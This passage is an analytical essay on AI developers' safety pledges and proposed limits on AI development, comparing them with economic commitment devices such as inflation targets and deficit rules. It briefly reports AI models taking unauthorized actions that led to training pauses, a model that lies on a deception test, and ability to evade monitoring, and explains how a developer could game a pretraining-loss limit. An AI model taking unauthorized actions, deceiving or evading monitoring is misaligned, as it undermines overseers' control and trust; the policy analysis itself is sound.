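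He believes people work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better chasing a personal best than a world record. An employee who endangers a roadmap goal still faces annoyed bosses and a worse performance review. He concedes this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training, and says it is an open question whether roadmaps will work as well.

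Anthropic could have waited until the old policy required a pause and then invoked its exception. Karnofsky preferred to act early because he expected that, if Anthropic waited, nobody would respond to the alarm and other developers would conclude that they could scrap such commitments whenever keeping them became inconvenient. Dropping the pledge early may lead them to much the same conclusion, although it is more honest than waiting.

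The change also coincided with a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* (2026) notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had just threatened to end a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its safeguards. The threat can't be the main explanation, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since February 2025. The same article quotes Chris Painter of METR, who took the revision as a sign that Anthropic needed to go into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

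### Whether it broke a promise

Habryka complains mainly about what Anthropic's employees had told people. He says they assured him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were at the time and never claimed that they could not change.

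Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable. He had argued for years that no company could secure its models against governments on that timescale, and says Anthropic's staff dismissed the objection. But he thinks a company that makes an unworkable promise should still answer for breaking it, because people relied on the promise. Some took jobs at Anthropic, or worried less about its work, because they believed it would stop if it had to.

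The policy's text always allowed for revision, which supports Anthropic's position, but the employees' statements support Habryka's. For more than two years, the company had the trust that comes with a commitment while remaining free to withdraw it.

Anthropic was more careful where a promise would have had legal force. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its response to SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which kept the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law. The new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises and campaigns for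 stricter rules. Most companies' lawyers would probably have advised the same approach, which suggests that legal enforcement can lead developers to promise less.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that investors and computing companies will not supply the money if the developer might decide not to release the model. Their main example was OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire him and his staff, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

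The prediction was right about the pause but less accurate in suggesting that a company could easily abandon its policy. The revision took Karnofsky a year of work, and Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had already built. His account also emphasizes rivals more than investors, though the two are hard to separate because investors would probably leave a company that fell behind.

### Other developers

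Other companies made promises that came due sooner. The xAI case below and both of those from 2026 come from Gallagher.

| Promise | When it came due | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023): a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far would go to research on controlling very capable AI | 2023–24, as the research team asked for its share | The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it |
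| Google (2023): publish safety information about major new models | March 2025, when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public | Google published the model's documentation about three weeks later |
| xAI (2025): release no model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | A week after xAI published the limit | xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent |
| OpenAI (2025): extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models rated "High" in hacking ability | February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI released the model and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard |
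| Google: new risk evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable | February 2026, with an updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode | Google relied on the previous model's evaluations, and published documentation for a newer model a week later |

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years but without a precise schedule. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total by 2026. Even so, press reports said the team never came close to getting its share. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had been struggling to get enough computing power for its research.

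In most of the other cases, the company argued that the promise did not apply. Google called its March 2025 release experimental and said documentation would follow, but sixty British legislators accused it of breaking its promise. xAI said its limit on lying was not meant for a coding model. Gallagher replies that deception is more worrying in a model that acts by itself, as coding models do. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no reliable way to measure that ability. Two outside experts who read the framework found nothing ambiguous in it. Google said it had done additional safety checks on Deep Think but did not publish them.

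Nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle these disputes before release. The Swiss and German debt brakes also contain disputable terms, but in those countries a parliament or a court eventually decides. The xAI case shows that a numerical limit does not remove the problem, because the company can still decide which models it covers. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit, much as EU deficits tend to settle near the 3 per cent limit.

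In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception similar to the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. It allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met them. If several developers have such exceptions, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

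### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has repeatedly given up revenue for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine examples that Amodei listed in October 2026 in reply to a critic. The clearest example is Mythos, a group of models with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Outsiders can check the dates more easily than the size of the lead or the reasons for the delay.

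Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, also stopped some work after their AI systems misbehaved that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that after three incidents, Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks and suspended some tests of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some model work. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act next time before they lost control of anything.

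In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. At the same time, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These "embedded evaluators" have roughly the same access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they had started work by November. Anthropic carried out a specific promise within about two months and went further than version 3.0 of its policy required. The step carries a risk for the company. Karnofsky had explained in February that outside reviewers see sensitive information, and that a company can hardly answer an unfair public judgement without revealing more of it.

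On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and that it says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing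 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Anthropic also announced that after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. The purpose is to slow a process in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking a promise.

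Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during the delay, so the January run can presumably use better methods than a November run would have. Both judgements could be right, because a delay can lose a company customers and prestige without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

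The group expects more from the waiting period, which would delay each improvement that feeds into the next one. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, the group estimates that it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges from the group's own model, which Lifland says probably underestimates the effect of the training delay slightly. The group's members also favour a much longer slowdown, which gives them some reason to see six weeks as too little.

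Some people doubted the delay was real. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would now refine the results, as it would have done anyway. But another thought a false claim this public would tempt an insider to expose it. The transfer of staff is also harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company is not satisfied by January, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether he decided correctly, because Anthropic has published no standard that the model's security and alignment must meet.

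*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This fits poorly with Hermle and Leicht's view that investors will not tolerate restraint. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors who accept a six-week delay may not accept the pause of several years that the old policy might have required.

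### How far the record can be trusted

Much of this history comes from the companies, which decide what to disclose. Karnofsky and Amodei were describing decisions they had made or supported, and the most persistent critics had distrusted these companies for years. Dates, published policies and test scores are fairly reliable. Even the people who worked at a company are mostly guessing when they say what it would have done without its policy.

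Counting broken promises would also be unfair to the developers that promised the most. Anthropic appears often here partly because it stated in detail when it would stop and because its staff write about their own failures. A company that promises only to "take appropriate measures" will never visibly break its word. Compliance rates for fiscal rules similarly favor governments that commit to less.

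The November 2026 delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage when nothing obliges it to, as defenders of discretion would hope. It is not evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises, because the company announced the delay only after deciding on it. The ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence for commitments, since Anthropic described them in advance and then put them in place. However, no developer in these cases stopped training a model because its own earlier policy required it to.

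## Whether the economic lessons carry over to AI limits

Few writers have applied the economics of commitment directly to AI developers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is an exception, but it concerns a single company. The debate about pacing AI development takes place mostly in company essays and on blogs, which rarely mention central banks or deficits. Most of the comparisons below are therefore inferences from the economic literature that nobody has tested on AI companies.

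### What a promise buys

Kydland and Prescott's argument depends on people acting on a promise before the promiser has to keep it. AI developers do benefit from promises in this way. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Legislators may also put off a strict law because companies have promised to restrain themselves. Once the engineers have joined and the bill has lapsed, the company already has what it wanted from the promise, much like a central bank after people have agreed their wages.

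The flood plain example is a closer parallel. Investors pay to train a model because they expect the developer to sell it. Once the model is trained, the money is spent, so the developer has a strong reason to release the model even if the safeguards are late. If investors were certain that the developer would refuse to release a model without safeguards, they would insist on having the safeguards ready first. Governments have a similar problem, because few regulators will want to switch off a system that hospitals and banks already depend on.

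However, competition and new information explain the main reversals to date better than time inconsistency does. One test is whether Anthropic would still have wanted to be held to its 2023 pledge if it had known what was coming. Karnofsky's account suggests not, since he thinks that pausing alone would have hurt the company badly and done little for the public. If he is right, binding one company more tightly would mostly change which company leads. An enforceable agreement would help if every developer preferred a joint slowdown to a race, but Karnofsky doubts that they all do, and a developer that prefers the race will slow down only if the law requires it to.

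### Who has to believe the promise

In the inflation model, a central bank that delivers zero inflation when people expect 2 per cent causes a recession. The effects of a safety limit depend less on what people expect. For example, a well-guarded AI model is harder to steal whether or not anyone expected the developer to guard it.

A central bank gains when people trust its promise of low inflation, but an AI developer can be hurt when rivals are certain it will stop at some threshold. Rivals that would like to slow down can then do so safely, while one that wants the lead knows when to speed up.

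The signals companies receive about each other's practices are also unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect that Amodei describes. But he worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

### Whether outsiders can see a breach

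Stokey's comparison of exchange rates with money growth applies well here. Anyone can check when a company released a model or published its documentation, but outsiders can't see how well it protects a model's weights or how it uses models internally. Internal use is now a large part of the worry. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

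Embedded evaluators can see some of this, but seeing it may not be enough. In Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, showing forecasters exactly what the policymaker had done did not lower inflation. Disclosure can also hurt the company that makes it. When OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of how well the company's models predict text, he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

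### Whether there is a next round

Concern for reputation restrains policymakers and developers only if they expect to need trust later. In the earlier inflation example, if the public forgives after a year, the policymaker keeps the promise only if they value next year at least half as much as this one. A developer that saw a better-than-even chance of someone winning the race for good within the year would not meet that condition, however patient it was otherwise. If the public never forgave, the developer would fall short once it put that chance above two in three. So the more seriously a company's leaders take the prospect of AI rapidly improving itself, the less their future reputation may restrain them.

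Some breaches may also be irreversible. A central bank can bring inflation back down by accepting a recession, but a company cannot recover model weights that thieves have copied. Halac and Yared conclude that a tight limit can be worth having even if governments sometimes break it, but this conclusion depends on each breach doing limited harm. Where one breach could be catastrophic, a later penalty is little use, and someone outside the company needs the power to prevent the breach. Reputation and fines are better suited to promises such as publishing documentation on time.

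### Rivals without a treaty

Rival developers resemble euro-area governments more than they do a central bank. An accident at one company could bring public anger and hasty laws on all of them, just as a default in one euro country threatens banks in the others. Developers also want leeway for themselves. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to loosen its limits if a rival is careless.

A developer that holds back may lose its customers, though, whereas a government that keeps its deficit small does not lose its taxpayers to a neighbour that borrows more. The euro governments also had a treaty, a Commission and a court before they first quarrelled over deficits. But developers may be more willing to report each other than finance ministers, who have reason to go easy on one another. A company may win customers by exposing a rival, although that motive also makes its accusations harder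 to trust.

An American law limiting AI would not bind China, just as a Stability Pact covering only some of the countries using the euro would not bind the rest. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

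### A common limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit in November 2026 based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. A model processes text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. The loss is

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

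Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on loss works without anyone guessing what those capabilities will be. He expects more "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

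This is a cap that rises as knowledge improves, much like the adaptive speed limit. In 2025, Anthropic could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. A loss limit would avoid part of that problem, because anyone with the figures can tell whether a loss is above or below it. The condition for lifting the cap is less clear. Pachocki has not specified the milestone, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that he doesn't say who would decide whether developers had met it. The EU's general escape clause had a similar gap, and governments kept it active long after output had recovered.

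Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but he listed three drawbacks. The most important is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Loss therefore misses whatever that stage adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

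| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable (Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)). A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have blocked little besides GPT-4.5 in that time. It would matter more today, because the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

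The Fed had a similar problem with its money target in 1982, when the link between money and spending changed. The link between loss and capability may weaken further once developers have a reason to get round the limit, an example of Goodhart's law. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make AI development more dangerous in one respect while slowing it overall.

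In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow development. He used 19 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose about 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. At those rates, a gain of 10 points would take about 17 months under a limit that held loss fixed, compared with 9 months without one.

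Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and he is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The developers in his data were free to improve both pretraining and the later stage of training. Under a limit, they would concentrate on the later stage and might progress at more than 52 per cent of the speed they would reach without one, unless that stage also needs better pretraining to keep improving. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could probably build still more capable systems without crossing the limit.

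A developer could also make its loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. If one token in a thousand of the test text belongs to some unimportant category, and the developer trains its model to give those tokens a probability of about *e*⁻⁵⁰, the average loss rises by roughly 50/1,000, or 0.05. That is more than twice the width of Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7.

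Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little more to see whether its loss falls suddenly. Ordinary research would make this harder, because the model's loss may also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a company changes how it divides text into tokens or trains the model to predict several tokens at once.

The problem with comparing companies is easier to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.92 per token, and the one that divides it into 160 has an average of 0.75. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for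 it was not hard.

Continued research under the limit creates the problem that most resembles the economics of commitment. Developers would keep discovering better training methods that they could not fully use. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised this point too. Larsen and colleagues warn that the unused methods could leak, or let a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly. The gain from breaking the limit would therefore grow every month, and a penalty that deterred everyone at first might not do so a year later. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power companies devote to AI research, which would slow the discoveries. But a company that broke such a cap could also speed up suddenly by moving computing power back to research.

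Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the figures. Developers would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, but someone would have to decide how to combine them. The EU's fiscal rules became hard to follow partly because governments kept adding measures and exceptions. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, even a first version with known flaws, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating, and developers could improve the standard over time.

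### A waiting period before AI builds AI

Amodei wants Congress to limit how quickly developers can use one AI model to build the next. In his November essay, as quoted by Lifland, he suggests a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a shorter, voluntary version of this waiting period.

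A waiting period has some advantages over a limit on loss, because it covers gains from every stage of training and gives evaluators time to study a model before it influences its successor. This resembles learning by waiting in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, but the limit in their model changes with the evidence, while a waiting period ends on schedule unless the agency extends it. If the law lets the agency lengthen the wait but not shorten it, political pressure could stop the agency from extending the wait but could not reduce it below 60 days.

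A developer could get around this wording by training a series of slightly better models, none of which was "significantly" more capable than the last. The developer would also have to decide what counts as using one model to improve another. Amodei himself describes a wide spectrum, from writing routine code that filters training data to designing a successor without human involvement. Asking the new model to fix a tool that the research team also uses falls somewhere in between, and only someone inside the company would know it had happened.

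Lifland's group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm the group's estimates. The delay is longer than one waiting period because each new generation has to wait, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's group generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement.

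These delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

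A short waiting period may still be worth having, because a limit people keep can do more good than a stricter one they break. Halac and Yared give the same reason for loosening a cap. The waiting period would also show whether evaluators can detect a violation while the stakes are still fairly low.

### Who would enforce the limits

Amodei would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Government agencies, or outside organisations they licensed, would test the models. He made a similar proposal in June, comparing AI oversight to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) reports that the June proposal limited the government's power to four kinds of risk,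 including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had safeguards against political favouritism.

Others would keep these decisions further from politicians. An article in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, proposed independent agencies for AI, and GovAI, a research organisation, has argued for supervisors like those who oversee banks. Bank supervisors read confidential records and can order changes before anything has gone wrong. These powers suit AI because outsiders can't see most breaches and some may be irreversible. But the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

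After the Supreme Court's removal rulings of June 2026, a US president could probably dismiss the heads of an AI agency at will, since the Court's exception for the Fed is unlikely to cover such an agency. Congress could still set the length of the waiting period by statute, so that shortening it would require a new law and not just a new agency head. But a president who opposed the limit could appoint officials who would not enforce it.

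Relying on several enforcers would help more, because a president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general or a judge. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they comply with the law. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a state may be reluctant to act against a company that employs many of its residents.

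Keeping a commitment also conflicts with keeping it up to date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow. If only Congress can change a limit, the limit may keep an outdated measure for years, but if an agency can change it overnight, developers will lobby the agency. A possible compromise follows Clayton and Schaab's central bank, which may change its inflation target only with one period's notice. An agency might be able to tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after, say, six months' public notice. An AI company could not then obtain an exemption for a model it was about to release, though it could still plan further ahead to get one.

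### Agreements without a law

Developers could instead try to slow down by agreement, but US antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products might qualify. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence because it held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

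Courts treat some technical standards more leniently, particularly those developed through an open process. An agreement on how to measure loss would therefore be legally safer than one on when to stop training. A company can also delay its own model, as Anthropic did. Under the proposal as Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits individually. This may carry less legal risk than signing a contract, although a court can infer an agreement from companies' conduct.

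In the economics of repeated games, an agreement among companies to slow AI development lasts if they can see who cheats and can retaliate. The same conditions sustain a price-fixing cartel, so the more effective a private agreement was, the more it might look like a cartel.

Encouragement from the White House does not remove the antitrust risk for AI companies that agree on limits. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited an accord the companies had reached at the White House to establish safety standards. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. Congress can grant an exemption or impose the limit itself, and a company that merely obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. The euro governments did not face this problem because they could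 sign a treaty.

### The case for discretion

Critics of binding limits can point to several measures that became outdated within a few years. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relied on that number alone could have missed some of the models it was meant to cover. Pretraining loss barely changed for three years while capabilities grew, and Anthropic's 2023 policy required safeguards the company later judged it could not build in time. If a legislature had enacted any of these early, it would have restrained the wrong companies or the wrong kind of research, and companies would have based their plans on the mistake.

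This uncertainty also matters in theory, because in the earlier example with shocks, discretion did better than a strict rule once the shocks were large enough. Few central banks have faced anything as unpredictable as AI, and a developer that sees a danger nobody anticipated should be able to respond at once. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 without any rule requiring it to.

Unilateral restraint may also just change which company leads. One person quoted by Scientific American said that Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, "would never slow down". If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the public gets AI from less careful companies. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices than one that has fallen behind.

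Mowshowitz replies that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that the example is still inadequate. The argument from competition also applies only to limits on one company. It favors a law that covers everyone, which Amodei now asks for. It is also a much weaker objection to limits on theft or misuse that hardly slow a developer down.

Early measures are likely to be wrong, which is a reason to make them easy to revise but not a reason to let the companies revise them. The comparison in the example depends on the size of the temptation as well as the size of the shocks. Discretion does worse as the temptation grows, and few central bankers have had as much to gain from a favourable judgement as the owners of a leading AI company. A cap preserves some of the benefit of discretion, since a developer that sees an unexpected danger can always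 do less than the cap allows. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but under full discretion the company alone would decide whether it had reached that point.
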